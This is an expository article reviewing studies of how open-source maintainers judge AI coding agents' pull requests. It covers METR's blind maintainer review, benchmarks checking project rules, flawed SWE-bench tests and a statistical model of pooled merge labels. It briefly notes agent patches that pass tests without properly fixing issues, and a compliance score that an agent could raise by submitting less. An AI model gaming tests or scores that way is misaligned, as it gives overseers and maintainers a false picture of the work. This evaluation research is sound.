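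*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) examined pull requests that maintainers had marked as low-quality AI output. Some broke the project's contribution guidelines or AI policy, which are local rules. But maintainers closed most of the pull requests without comment or review. They may have tired of explaining, followed a policy of not replying, or discussed the matter privately.

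The share of unmerged pull requests with no explanation also depends on how hard researchers look for one. In *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026) studied 326 unmerged fixes from the same collection that Abujadallah and colleagues used. The share without an explanation was only 4.0%, compared with 49.3% in Abujadallah and colleagues' study. Abujadallah and colleagues left out the agent Codex, but leaving it out of Alam and colleagues' sample raises the share only to 5.5%.

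Much of the difference probably comes from the rules for assigning a cause. Alam and colleagues also read the code changes and commit history, and checked linked issues to see whether another pull request had solved the problem. This method finds real reasons, but it can also produce wrong ones. They attributed 50 of Codex's 91 unmerged fixes to failing tests, but a maintainer may have closed some of those for a different reason, such as a design that nobody wanted to maintain, without saying so.

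### A blind review of 296 patches

Another weakness of comments and coded reasons is that reviewers often know whether an agent wrote the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how willing they would be to accept a revision without asking for further explanation if it had passed the automated checks. For every type of change, more respondents rated the AI-generated revision below the human one than above it. The counts were 81 to 39 for added tests and 146 to 21 for refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does. The changes were hypothetical, but the answers suggest that a merge decision may partly reflect who wrote the code.

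METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to remove this influence in a study published in March 2026. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 Python repositories in which an automated grader runs tests on each proposed fix. METR recruited four active maintainers: two from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one from Sphinx, which generates documentation, and one from pytest, a testing framework. They reviewed 296 agent patches for 95 issues. The patches came from four Anthropic models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.7 Sonnet, 4 Opus and 4.5 Sonnet, and from OpenAI's GPT-5.

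METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the repository as it stood when the issue was open. The maintainers knew that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones. They either accepted a patch or requested changes, gave their main reason if they requested changes, and estimated how far the patch had come towards being ready to merge. They had no automated checks to consult, though METR told them the patches had passed tests. METR also asked them to ignore missing tests, since nobody had told the agents to write any.

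For the main comparison, METR assumed maintainers would reject every patch that failed the automated grader. To check this, it showed them 31 such patches for 27 issues, and they found a wrongly failed patch for only one issue.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged years earlier. They approved 68%. METR treated this as the highest score that a patch could reasonably expect from these reviewers and divided the agents' approval rates by it:

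$$\text{adjusted rate} = \frac{\text{approval rate}}{0.68}$$

An agent with 34% approval therefore scores 50%. The maintainers' rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below the grader's after this adjustment and 34.9 points below without it. The two gaps imply that maintainers approved just under 40% of the agent patches that had passed the tests.

The adjustment relies on a 68% rate estimated from only 47 human patches, and METR's margin of error leaves out the uncertainty in that rate. With a sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between roughly 17 and 30 points, substantial even at the low end.

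The size of the gap varied by project:

| Repository | Maintainers | Adjusted gap in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 2 | 18.3 | 4.6 |
| Sphinx | 1 | 23.3 | 4.1 |
| pytest | 1 | 43.1 | 5.2 |

The difference between pytest and scikit-learn is too large to be explained by the choice of patches alone. Pytest may have stricter or less familiar conventions. But only one person reviewed the pytest patches, so the table doesn't show whether the difference comes from the project's standards or the reviewer's own.

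METR doesn't conclude that agents can't pass review. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually revise after feedback. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the rejections. The models date from between mid-2024 and late 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones, so the 24 points are not an estimate for current agents.

### Verbose code and broken project rules

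METR asked maintainers to choose between three main reasons for a refusal. The patch might fail to fix the issue, break other code, or have poor code quality. The balance changed from model to model:

- Claude 3.7 Sonnet won many more approvals than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also caught more patches that passed the tests without properly fixing the issue.
- Claude 4 Opus gained few approvals over 3.7 Sonnet. More of its patches passed the tests, only for maintainers to refuse them over code quality.
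- Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on 4 Opus mainly in code quality.
- GPT-5 passed the tests about as often as Claude 4 Opus (61 patches against 60), but its code quality was substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models.

METR defines "code quality" problems as code that is verbose, fails to conform to standards, or has similar faults, so the category covers local fit as well as transferable quality. If METR had included the two invented projects from earlier, Alder's maintainer would have ticked "code quality" for a patch that added a needless table of defaults, and Birch's would have ticked it for a patch that didn't use the existing table.

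The improvement from Claude 4 Opus to 4.5 Sonnet could therefore mean that the newer model writes tidier code everywhere, or that it is better at identifying a repository's conventions.

An earlier and smaller review by METR, published in August 2025, separated some of these faults. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. It passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of its runs. METR's staff then read one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged that none was ready to merge:

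| Problem | 4 attempts that passed the tests | 11 attempts that failed them |
|---|---|---|
| Main function wrong or missing | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests | 100% | 91% |
| Documentation missing or below project standards | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting, linting or type errors | 75% | 73% |
| Other code quality problems | 50% | 64% |

Linting is an automatic search for suspicious or badly styled code. Linting errors were about equally common whether or not the code worked, although the first column describes only four attempts. Most would also be quick to fix. METR estimated that the attempts that passed needed another 26 minutes of work on average, while the original tasks had taken people 1.3 hours.

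One task shows a difference that tests would miss. The agent had to write a function that cuts a string without splitting an emoji or other visible character. Both versions need to know how many such characters the string contains:

```javascript
numClusters = numGraphemeClusters( str );   // human
breaks = findAllBreaks( str );              // agent
count = breaks.length + 1;
```

The human author called an existing function, while the agent wrote `findAllBreaks` itself and added three argument checks that the human version doesn't have. As with the invented `make_slug` helper, contributors have to know about the existing function to avoid rewriting it.

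The people judging these attempts were not the projects' maintainers, and they knew an agent had done the work. They also used the human solution as a reference when estimating how much work remained, which could make a harmless difference look like a defect. The blind study is therefore better evidence of what maintainers would accept, though its categories are less informative about why.

### When maintainers refuse code their project merged

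In METR's blind study, current maintainers requested changes to about a third of the 47 human-written patches, even though all of them had previously been accepted. Most of these objections seem to have been small, since the reviewers rated the average human patch as 90% of the way to being ready to merge. METR takes this as a sign that the last stage of review involves subjective judgement.

Two maintainers of the same project may want different things. The project's standards may also have changed since the original merge, so that code which followed the conventions of its time now looks dated. The artificial setting may have affected the reviewers' decisions too, because they lacked the automated checks and the original discussion. Some may have recognised a patch already in their codebase, which would have raised the approval rate.

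These explanations have different consequences. Imagine that each reviewer's decision on a human patch is an independent draw with a 68% chance of approval. Two reviewers would then agree on a patch with probability

$$0.68^2 + 0.32^2 \approx 0.56$$

which is little better than tossing a coin. If instead every refusal came from a newer standard that all current maintainers share, the two would always agree. The 68% is compatible with both extremes. METR had two reviewers for scikit-learn but divided the patches between them at random, so it has no patch on which to compare their judgements.

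*Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues, 2021) provides more direct evidence of disagreement. It covers 49,694 reviews from OpenStack, software for running cloud services, and Qt, a toolkit for building applications. Reviewers in both projects give each revision of a patch a positive or negative score. Depending on the project, between 15% and 37% of the revisions studied received both positive and negative scores.

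In one case from Qt, a reviewer gave a patch the top score of +2 and another gave it −2, arguing that its scope should be broader. They discussed it for five days without agreeing. The author abandoned the patch a month later and never submitted another to Qt.

That outcome was not typical, since the projects still merged 71% of patches whose positive and negative scores were equally strong. Problems outside the code, such as release plans or someone else's work on the same problem, were unusually common among abandoned patches with strongly opposed scores, so the sharpest disputes were not mainly about style. Reviewers could also see one another's scores, and may have given way to a colleague or felt obliged to find a fault that the colleague had missed. The 15% to 37% therefore doesn't measure how often they would disagree if each judged alone.

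This kind of disagreement complicates the idea of local fit, because a contributor may have to match the preferences of whoever reviews the change. Old merge labels may also be out of date if the project's rules have changed. METR could separate these two problems by giving both scikit-learn maintainers the same old patches. If both rejected a patch, that would point to a change in the project's standards or a flaw that the original reviewers missed, whereas a rejection by only one would point to personal judgement.

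## Benchmarks that test compliance with a project's own rules

Maintainers judge a change as a whole, so their decisions seldom show which rule it broke. Benchmarks can test one rule at a time. In 2026, several research groups built benchmarks that use tests to check whether a change works and separately check requirements the tests leave out, such as the form of a commit message or the kind of error a function raises.

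How specific these requirements are to one project depends largely on where the researchers found them. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) introduced SWE-CC, whose requirements come from projects' documentation for contributors. Yu and colleagues, who described Django's `distinct()` bug, built SWE-Shield from review discussions. SWE-Gate, by He and colleagues, applies reviewers' demands to other projects. A separate paper by He and colleagues, the source of the Jinja and Tiktoken examples, introduced RepoNormBench, which combines documented rules with practices found in the code. *SWE-NFI* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses common advice about Python rather than any project's own rules.

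| Benchmark | Source of the rules | Size | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-CC | documentation of 12 projects | 823 rules | programs |
| SWE-Shield | review discussions in 6 projects | 1,787 constraints | vote of three language models |
| SWE-Gate | review comments, applied to other projects | 303 tasks | tests |
| RepoNormBench | documentation, settings, code and tests of 6 projects | 160 norms | tests and programs |
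| SWE-NFI | research papers, developers' discussions, Python guidelines | 92 rules | programs |

### From a sentence to a checker

SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, has this rule for commit messages: "Keep the first line 71 characters or less". Dang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 turn such sentences into programs. The model first split each sentence into single obligations, each with a condition (the contributor makes a commit) and a required behaviour (the first line has at most 71 characters). It then wrote a checker with one function for each half. Simplified, the one for SymPy's rule looks like this:

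```python
def applies_to(run):
    return run.commits

def passes(commit):
    first_line = commit.message.splitlines()[0]
    return len(first_line) <= 71
```

If the first function finds nothing, the rule doesn't apply and doesn't count for or against the agent. The researchers ran every checker on small invented cases, usually one that follows the rule, one that breaks it and one the rule doesn't cover.

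The 12 projects' documentation yielded 1,759 obligations. Only 989 set a definite standard that an agent's run could provide evidence about, and excluding 166 recommendations left 823. Two software engineers reviewed 150 of the checkers, and their verdicts imply that about 87% of the full set are correct. Most of the disputed checkers applied a rule too broadly, which can make an agent look worse than it is.

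Only 294 checkers determine exactly whether a rule was followed. The rest look for a visible sign of compliance. For example, Django requires the first line of a commit message to be in the past tense and end with a full stop. The full stop is easy to check. For the tense, the program looks for a verb that ends in "-ed" or appears in a list of 118 irregular forms, and its results matched a reader's on 99.6% of 3,661 commits. Other rules are harder to reduce to a pattern. The astronomy library astropy writes its name in lower case for the software and with a capital for the project behind it, and a word list can't distinguish the two meanings in a sentence. When models had to look up the rules themselves, using only the exact checkers changed each model's compliance rate by less than five percentage points.

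### How often agents broke documented rules

Dang and colleagues reused the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified but asked the models for a complete contribution, including tests, documentation, a commit and a pull request description. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5, each in two agent programs. None of the four was among the strongest models available by December 2026.

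In the first condition, the agents received the web address of the project's guidelines and an instruction to read them before starting. They fixed between 75% and 94% of the issues, depending on the model and program, but broke 43.1% of the applicable rules that the checkers could decide. A typical run that fixed its issue broke about eight rules.

Rules about AI-assisted contributions account for much of that total. Eleven of the 12 projects have such rules, which include disclosing which tools the contributor used. They apply to nearly every run, and agents followed them only 15% to 21% of the time. Multiplying the number of graded rules in each category by its violation rate gives about 31,000 violations in this condition, of which about 12,200, or 39%, concern AI-assisted contributions. Without that category, the violation rate would be about 33%. Some of these rules require a person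 to certify that they have read and understood the change, which an agent working alone can't honestly do.

An agent can also get a higher compliance rate by doing less. Dang and colleagues give the example of a one-line commit without a pull request description, which is subject to six rules and passes them all. A fuller submission with a description and a release note is subject to 24 rules and passes 23, so it scores lower despite being the better contribution. They therefore also report how many of a project's rules applied to each run.

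### How different the projects' rules are

One of the agents wrote this commit message for Django:

```
Fixed #29528 -- Made URLValidator reject invalid characters in the username and password.
```

The commit message follows Django's rules on tense and punctuation and includes the required issue number. Flask, another Python web framework, forbids issue numbers in commit messages. At 89 characters, the line would also exceed SymPy's length limit. No single format can satisfy both Django's and Flask's rules, so an agent has to know which project it is working in.

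This conflict is clear evidence of local rules, and neither choice makes the software better. Dang and colleagues go further and conclude that such rules are strictly project-specific, because only 12 of the 823, or 1.5%, resemble a rule in another project. They measured resemblance by Jaccard similarity, the number of words that two rules share divided by the number of different words in both together:

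$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Here *A* and *B* are the sets of content words in the two rules, which exclude words like "the" and "or". The researchers counted two rules as similar if *J* was at least 0.6.

Two rules can mean much the same thing but share few words. Suppose another project's guide reads "Limit commit summaries to 72 characters". This rule and SymPy's sentence contain ten different content words between them and share only "characters", so *J* is 0.1. Opposite rules can also count as identical, as "Include the issue number" and "Do not include the issue number" would if the measure ignored "do" and "not".

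The way the researchers collected the rules lowers the overlap further. They looked for requirements specific to each repository and counted a reference to an outside standard such as PEP 8 as one rule, although PEP 8 contains dozens of conventions that Python projects share. They also left out recommendations. Django's 72-character limit is almost the same as SymPy's, but Django's documentation allows exceptions, so the limit isn't among the 823 rules.

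Several of the remaining rules would be ordinary in most Python projects. For example, Astropy's rules require contributors to document every public function and not to raise Python's catch-all `Exception`. The 1.5% therefore reflects differences in how projects word their rules, and the true overlap in content is probably much larger. Measuring it would require comparing rules on the same subject and sorting the pairs into those that agree, those that differ but could both be followed, and those that conflict. Dang and colleagues give the Django and Flask conflict as an example but do not count other conflicts.

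### Constraints from review discussions

Documentation leaves out many of the design choices that reviewers care about. To find these, Yu and colleagues had a language model read review threads, six comments at a time, and extract each design suggestion. The model then compared the first and last versions of the code to see whether the contributor had adopted it. Related suggestions became one constraint, which describes a problem, the possible solutions and when each is suitable. The researchers excluded simple style rules and descriptions of bugs. After people checked which constraints were relevant to which issues, 495 issues remained, with 1,787 constraints attached.

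The evaluation covered several agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all of which have stronger successors. For each agent, between 33% and 50% of patches satisfied their constraints.

The share of satisfactory patches can be low even if agents meet most constraints, because a patch counts as satisfactory only if it meets every constraint that applies to it, and each issue has 3.6 constraints on average. An agent that met each of three constraints 80% of the time, independently, would satisfy all three in 0.8³ ≈ 51% of its patches. Between 13% and 24% of patches had no applicable constraint, and these also count against the score. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the harder set of issues, 50% of patches were satisfactory and 37% violated at least one constraint, so it met every applicable constraint in 57% of the patches that had any.

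Whether a patch passed its tests was almost unrelated to whether it met its constraints. Yu and colleagues measured the association with Cramér's *V*, which never exceeded 0.12. On the harder issues, 53% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's patches that passed the tests met their constraints, compared with 48% of those that failed.

Some of this independence follows from the benchmark's design, since the researchers removed constraints that merely described a bug. Grading errors would also hide a real association. Three language models judged the patches by majority vote, and their verdicts matched human experts' verdicts in 80.8% of a sample. The low association shows that tests are a poor substitute for checking these constraints, but it can't show that the constraints are local.

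Some of the constraints clearly apply beyond a single project. In one Django issue, the constraint was to catch only `BlockingIOError` when trying to lock a file, because catching the broader `OSError` could hide other failures. Catching only the error you expect is standard advice in Python, and a reviewer in another project could well have made the same comment, although Yu and colleagues present the constraint as repository-specific knowledge that agents consistently miss.

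They also found that four models working on the same issues violated 377 different constraints between them, and all four violated 35 of these. They attribute the shared failures to repository knowledge that general training doesn't provide. If missing local knowledge were the main cause of violations, though, we might expect the models to fail on more of the same constraints. The comparison is imperfect because a constraint may apply to one model's patch and not another's.

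### Demands that apply in other projects

SWE-Gate's transferred demands are better suited to showing reviewers' general expectations. For each task, He and colleagues put a bug into a working repository and wrote two reference repairs that fix it, only one of which meets the reviewer's demand. This ensures that fixing the bug doesn't by itself meet the demand and that one repair can do both.

The models tested were GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, an old and much weaker model. The 221 violations among 644 working repairs give an overall rate of 34%. GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate, at 30%, and GPT-4o-mini the highest, at 54%. OpenAI has since released stronger models than the three of its own tested here.

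The two largest categories are error semantics, which covers 152 of the 303 tasks, and schemas, metadata and typing, which covers 143. A task can belong to more than one. He and colleagues did not divide their categories into local and general, but most contain a principle that applies anywhere and a detail that a contributor would have to look up:

| Category | General principle | What depends on the project |
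|---|---|---|
| Error semantics | an error should identify what went wrong | which type of error callers already handle |
| Schemas, metadata and typing | data should match its declared type | which fields and types the project uses |
| Compatibility | existing users' code should keep working | which interfaces those users rely on |
| Missing and empty values | "not set" differs from "set to nothing" | which value means "not set" |
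| Resource cleanup | release what you open | very little |

Jinja's configurable "undefined" value for empty sequences is an example of the fourth row.

Models can meet many of these constraints through general skill alone. When they weren't told the constraint, about 51% of their working repairs met it anyway. An arbitrary local rule, such as Django's rule that commit messages use the past tense, would be much harder to meet that way.

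### Rules from common practice

Xue and colleagues derived their 92 rules from 35 research papers, discussions in popular Python projects and guidelines such as PEP 8. The rules are the same for every project. For example, they ban clauses that catch every possible error and penalise functions with too many branches. Even these rules include conventions, such as underscores in function names, and the researchers chose some of the numerical limits themselves.

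To find suitable tasks, they scored 226,955 file changes from merged pull requests in 100 popular Python projects, comparing the number of rules that each file satisfied before and after:

| Effect on the rule score | File changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Better | 6,775 | 3.0% |
| Unchanged | 211,914 | 93.4% |
| Worse | 7,566 | 3.3% |
| Scoring error | 700 | 0.3% |

Merged changes were slightly more likely to lower a file's score than to raise it, even though the researchers had searched for pull requests that contained words related to code improvement. Maintainers evidently don't require each change to bring the code closer to these rules. The score is too coarse to show that maintainers ignore the rules, because a file that already breaks one can break it again without losing a point. The data also contain no rejected changes, which might have scored worse.

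The benchmark has 188 tasks that ask an agent to improve existing code without changing what it does. The agents included OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, neither the newest version. No agent kept the code's required behaviour in more than 70% of its outputs. In the outputs that did keep it, the agents often improved the code about as much as the human developers had. Codex improved error handling, library use and coding style slightly more than the developers, and one GPT-4.1 agent narrowly beat them on documentation. Every agent did worse than the developers at simplifying a program's logic.

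The agents hadn't seen the 92 rules, so models already know much of this common practice. The results aren't directly comparable with the 43.1% in SWE-CC, because one benchmark measures improvement and the other counts violations. SWE-CC also has no human baseline, and the people who originally fixed the 500 issues may have broken many of the same rules.

### What changes when agents have the rules

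If agents break local rules only because they don't know them, giving them the rules should solve the problem. All four benchmarks of project rules and reviewers' demands include a version of this test. The rates below measure different things, so only the comparison within each row is meaningful:

| Benchmark and model | Violations without the rules supplied | With them | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
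| SWE-CC, average of four models | 43% | 34% | 20% |
| SWE-Shield, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | 31% | 17% |
| SWE-Gate, GPT-5.5 | 45% | 30% | 35% |
| RepoNormBench, contribution norms, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 66% | 51% | 23% |

SWE-CC put all of a project's extracted rules into one file in the agent's working environment, which raised compliance by an average of 8.75 percentage points. Agents without the file could have found the rules online, but only 28.9% of runs tried to fetch them and 12.6% retrieved any. The gain therefore comes mostly from making sure the agent has the rules. GPT-5.6 Luna gained 12 to 16 points, while Kimi K2.5 gained one point in one of the agent programs, where it opened the file in fewer than half of its runs.

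The gain also varied with the kind of rule. These are the compliance rates in OpenHands, one of the two agent programs:

| Kind of rule | Web address only | Rules in one file |
|---|---|---|
| Language and framework style | 84% | 86% |
| Tests and test style | 71% | 75% |
| Commits | 63% | 90% |
| Documentation | 62% | 63% |
| Pull request and release information | 40% | 59% |
| AI-assisted contributions | 21% | 31% |

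Agents already followed most of the style rules, and giving them the written rules made little difference. Dang and colleagues attribute this to the models' training on ordinary code, which suggests that most of these rules match common practice. Agents could not reliably guess the commit rules but followed nine in ten once they had the text, as we would expect of rules that are local and easy to apply.

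RepoNormBench shows a similar divide. The models tested were DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, all much weaker than GPT-6 Astra, which helped the researchers write the benchmark's checks. Without extra guidance, the agents followed 88% to 96% of the norms about how the program behaves and what other code can call, but only 25% to 34% of the norms about contributions, such as adding tests and changelog entries. When He and colleagues supplied norms that their system had gathered from each repository in advance, compliance with contribution norms rose to between 33% and 49%. General documentation about how the repository works made little difference.

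In every row of the first table, most violations remained after the agents received the rules. Some of these are probably grading errors, and a few rules are impossible for an agent to follow. But agents also failed to apply rules they had read. In SWE-Shield, one agent learned that it should reuse the project's existing functions for finding a minimum and maximum. It recognised that they existed but still duplicated their logic for some cases in its revised patch.

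The SWE-Shield result may also overstate the value of the rules, because Yu and colleagues gave agents the rules together with a chance to revise a finished patch. A second attempt without the rules might have removed some of the violations.

Extra rules can make the main task harder. In SWE-Gate, the share of working repairs fell for all four models, from 72% to 62% for GPT-5.4-mini, and most models in SWE-Shield also passed fewer tests after revising their patches. In SWE-CC, the success rate hardly changed. In RepoNormBench, it rose by 6 to 9 points, although this could be chance. The kind of rule may explain the difference, since redesigning a program's error handling can break it and shortening a commit message can't.

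### Tests that contain one project's choices

All of these comparisons measure whether the code works by whether it passes the tests. But the tests usually come from the pull request that originally fixed the issue, and they can depend on choices its author happened to make.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from pylint, a program that checks Python code. The task was to make pylint's diagrams show the types that programmers had declared. The original author wrote a new function for this called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import it by name:

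```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

The task description never mentions that name. An agent could produce the right diagrams with a function called `read_annotation`, and the tests would stop at this line with an error.

OpenAI examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently. In 49 of them (35.5%), the tests required details of this sort and rejected solutions that worked. At least 9.8% of the whole benchmark therefore has this problem.

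The name `get_annotation` is more local than a project convention. An agent that follows the conditional rule can learn from pylint's code how the project names functions, but it can't look up the name of a function that doesn't exist yet, so it has to guess or remember it. The tests for a Django task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and its written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1.

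OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The four main causes are overly strict tests, vague descriptions, misleading descriptions and tests that accept incomplete work. The auditors gave their investigating agents access to each repository so that they could tell which missing details could be inferred from the nearby code and conventions and which could not. Under that standard, a task can fairly require an agent to follow a project's conventions, but not to reproduce one author's unstated choices.

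These flaws affect the results from SWE-Shield, which takes its issues and tests from both benchmarks. If some patches fail only because of a function's name, the measured link between passing tests and good design will be weaker than the real one. The pass rates of 13% to 43% on its harder issues are also out of date. OpenAI reports that the best result on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

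### Broken rules and merge decisions

None of these benchmarks includes a maintainer's decision to merge or reject the agent's work. A violation means that a change departs from a written rule or an earlier reviewer's request. Maintainers can ask for a correction, make it themselves, overlook the violation or reject the change.

Maintainers would also miss many violations. Dang and colleagues found half of the violations in the record of the agent's work, for example when the agent had not run the test suite before committing. A maintainer who sees only the finished pull request can't tell whether the agent ran the tests on its own machine.

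SWE-CC labels rules "mandatory" based on the documentation's wording, not on what maintainers enforce. Items on a project's merge checklist count as mandatory, which is reasonable, but so do some politely worded suggestions if only one outcome would satisfy them. Each violation has the same weight in the score, although a maintainer might fix an overlong commit message in seconds but close a pull request that conceals its use of AI.

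Projects sometimes accept code that breaks sensible requirements. Yu and colleagues noticed that some of the original patches, which developers had approved, did not fully meet the relevant design constraints. Another common requirement is that a new test should fail on the code before the fix. SWE-CC's checkers could seldom determine whether this requirement was met. Most of the merged performance fixes in *Merged, Not Measured* did not meet it, although their projects may not have had such a rule.

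Full compliance is also much rarer than approval. In RepoNormBench, the best agent produced a working change that met every norm in 10 of 121 tasks (8%). In METR's blind review, maintainers approved just under 40% of the agent patches that had passed their tests. The two studies used different agents, tasks and instructions, so the gap is only suggestive, but the maintainers are unlikely to have insisted on every rule.

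A direct test would run SWE-CC's checkers on real pull requests and compare the merged ones with the rejected ones within each project. It should use the first version of each pull request, before reviewers asked for corrections. Of the 823 checkers, 750 need only the submitted files, the commit messages or a comparison of the old and new code, and grading a run takes about a fifth of a second. The results would show which written rules maintainers enforce by rejecting a change, which they enforce by asking for a revision, and which they ignore.

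## What pooled merge labels can teach: a statistical analysis

Developers can train a model on a project's merge labels without first listing the project's rules, because the model learns whatever separates merged changes from rejected ones. When the labels come from thousands of projects, it could learn sound engineering, a convention that half of the projects oppose, or just signs of which project received the change. This section uses a simple equation for the merge decision to work out when each of these will happen. The calculations apply that equation to invented projects and are not findings about deployed agents.

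### A model of the merge decision

Let *p* be the probability that repository *r* merges a change *x*. The model is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_r + q(x) + w_r\,s(x)$$

The baseline *b*ᵣ is the project's general readiness to merge, like the intercept in the multilevel model. The term *q*(*x*) is the change's transferable quality, which doesn't depend on *r*. The style *s*(*x*) is +½ if the change uses the first of two workable options and −½ if it uses the second. The weight *w*ᵣ is the strength and direction of the project's preference between them. It is positive if the maintainers prefer the first option, negative if they prefer the second, and zero if they have no preference.

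In the earlier example, Alder merged 40% of changes that used a shared helper and 80% of those that didn't, and Birch did the reverse. Both projects have a baseline of 0.49, but the weight on using a helper is −1.79 in Alder and +1.79 in Birch. One style choice is enough to show the main effects, although real decisions involve many, and some closures have nothing to do with the code.

### Hidden repository, conflicting styles

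Suppose the training data contain only diffs and labels. The most a model can learn is the average merge rate for changes like *x*:

$$P(\text{merge}\mid x) = \sum_r P(r\mid x)\;\sigma\big(b_r+q(x)+w_r\,s(x)\big)$$

Here σ turns log-odds back into a probability, and *P*(*r* | *x*) is the share of such changes that went to repository *r*.

If Alder and Birch each contribute 500 pull requests, half of them with a shared helper, the pooled merge rate is 60% with the helper and 60% without it. The model learns no preference, although both maintainers have a strong one. If Birch contributes 900 and Alder 100, Birch's preference dominates:

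| | Birch | Alder | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a shared helper | 360 of 450 merged | 20 of 50 merged | 76% |
| Without one | 180 of 450 merged | 40 of 50 merged | 44% |

The gap between 76% and 44% is 1.39 in log-odds. This is close to 1.43, the average of the two projects' weights when each is weighted by its share of the labels (0.9 × 1.79 − 0.1 × 1.79). An agent that followed the learned preference would always use a shared helper. Birch would merge 80% of its changes, but Alder would merge only 40%, compared with 80% if the agent left the helper out.

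Each project influences the model in proportion to its number of labels. Ten projects like Alder, with 90 labels each, would only balance one project like Birch, with 900, so the model would favor neither side even though ten of the eleven projects agreed. A cap such as Zhu and colleagues' 2,000 pull requests per repository limits this dominance but doesn't remove the conflict between projects.

Merge labels pooled across projects still reflect code quality. If better code raises the chance of a merge in every project, it also raises the average chance across projects, as long as the better code doesn't go mainly to stricter projects. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) proves a similar result for users who have different goals but share a dislike of unsafe behaviour. If the shared penalty is large enough to outweigh any difference in goals, a single reward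 model trained on everyone's comparisons ranks every safe option above every unsafe one.

They also show how one group can determine the rest of the ranking. In a simulation, most users wanted an agent to keep its speed near zero, and they contributed ten times as much data as those who wanted it to move fast. The learned reward still favoured safe behaviour, but it overrated slow movement. The same could happen with merge labels. A patch that deletes the wrong file would score badly whichever projects dominated the data, but the score for a shared helper would depend on which projects supplied the most labels.

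Hiding the repository can also make a real effect look smaller. In the earlier example, including tests multiplied the odds of a merge by six in both the lenient and the strict project. When the two are pooled, it multiplies the odds by only 4.5, as the merge rate rises from 40% without tests to 75% with them. Confounding doesn't explain the drop, because tests were equally common in both projects. *Making apples from oranges* explains that an odds ratio changes whenever a model leaves out something that predicts the outcome, and Pearce (2026), in *Collapsibility in case-control studies*, makes the same point about medical data. The direction of the quality effect is therefore safer to interpret than its size.

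### Hidden repository, different baselines

A style can also gain credit without any maintainer wanting it. Suppose two projects receive 1,000 pull requests each. The lenient one merges 90% and the strict one 40%. Some harmless feature, such as a full stop at the end of the title, appears in 90% of the pull requests to the lenient project and 10% of those to the strict one:

| | Lenient project | Strict project | Pooled |
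|---|---|---|---|
| With the feature | 810 of 900 (90%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 850 of 1,000 (85%) |
| Without it | 90 of 100 (90%) | 360 of 900 (40%) | 450 of 1,000 (45%) |

The full stop makes no difference in either project, but the pooled merge rate is 40 percentage points higher with it. The false gap is the difference in where the changes went multiplied by the difference in baselines:

$$(0.9-0.1)\times(0.9-0.4)=0.40$$

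The false credit is 1.94 in log-odds, larger than the 1.79 for tests in the previous example. Collecting more pull requests from the same two projects would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it.

Baselines in real repositories differ by about as much as these. In *Merged, Not Measured*, repositories that had merged at most 40% of their earlier agent pull requests accepted 33% of the performance fixes, while those that had merged over 90% accepted 84%.

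In *Beyond Simpson's Paradox*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied commit messages with a line crediting a co-author, usually a person, and found that the line's apparent effect on merging depends on which pull requests are compared. Among 33,596 pull requests by five agents, the merge rate was 53.8% with such a line and 79.8% without it. Much of that difference came from Codex, which had a high merge rate and rarely added the line. Among Devin's pull requests alone, the merge rate was 33.5 percentage points higher with the line. When the researchers compared Devin's pull requests within the same repositories, the gap was 1.6 points and could easily have been due to chance.

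A model trained on all five agents' labels could therefore learn to leave the line out, and a model trained on Devin's labels could learn to add it. The within-repository comparison supports neither lesson, but it is imprecise because it needs repositories that received pull requests both with and without the line, and Devin opened only 199 without it.

### Why a good test score may not help

False credit can make a reward model look accurate. In the example with the full stops, a classifier that used only the title's punctuation would have an AUC of 0.72, and one that used only the project's identity would have an AUC of 0.77, both without any information about the code. Guessing gives 0.5, and within either project neither classifier would do better than that.

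Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model of this general kind in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*. They divided 38,241 real conversations between people and coding agents into about 152,000 units of work, each starting with a user's request and ending when the agent finished. Only 6% of these units had a merge label. A model trained on those labels reached an AUC of 0.64 on held-out work. The calculation above shows why this AUC needs to be checked within repositories before anyone treats it as evidence that the model learned to identify good code.

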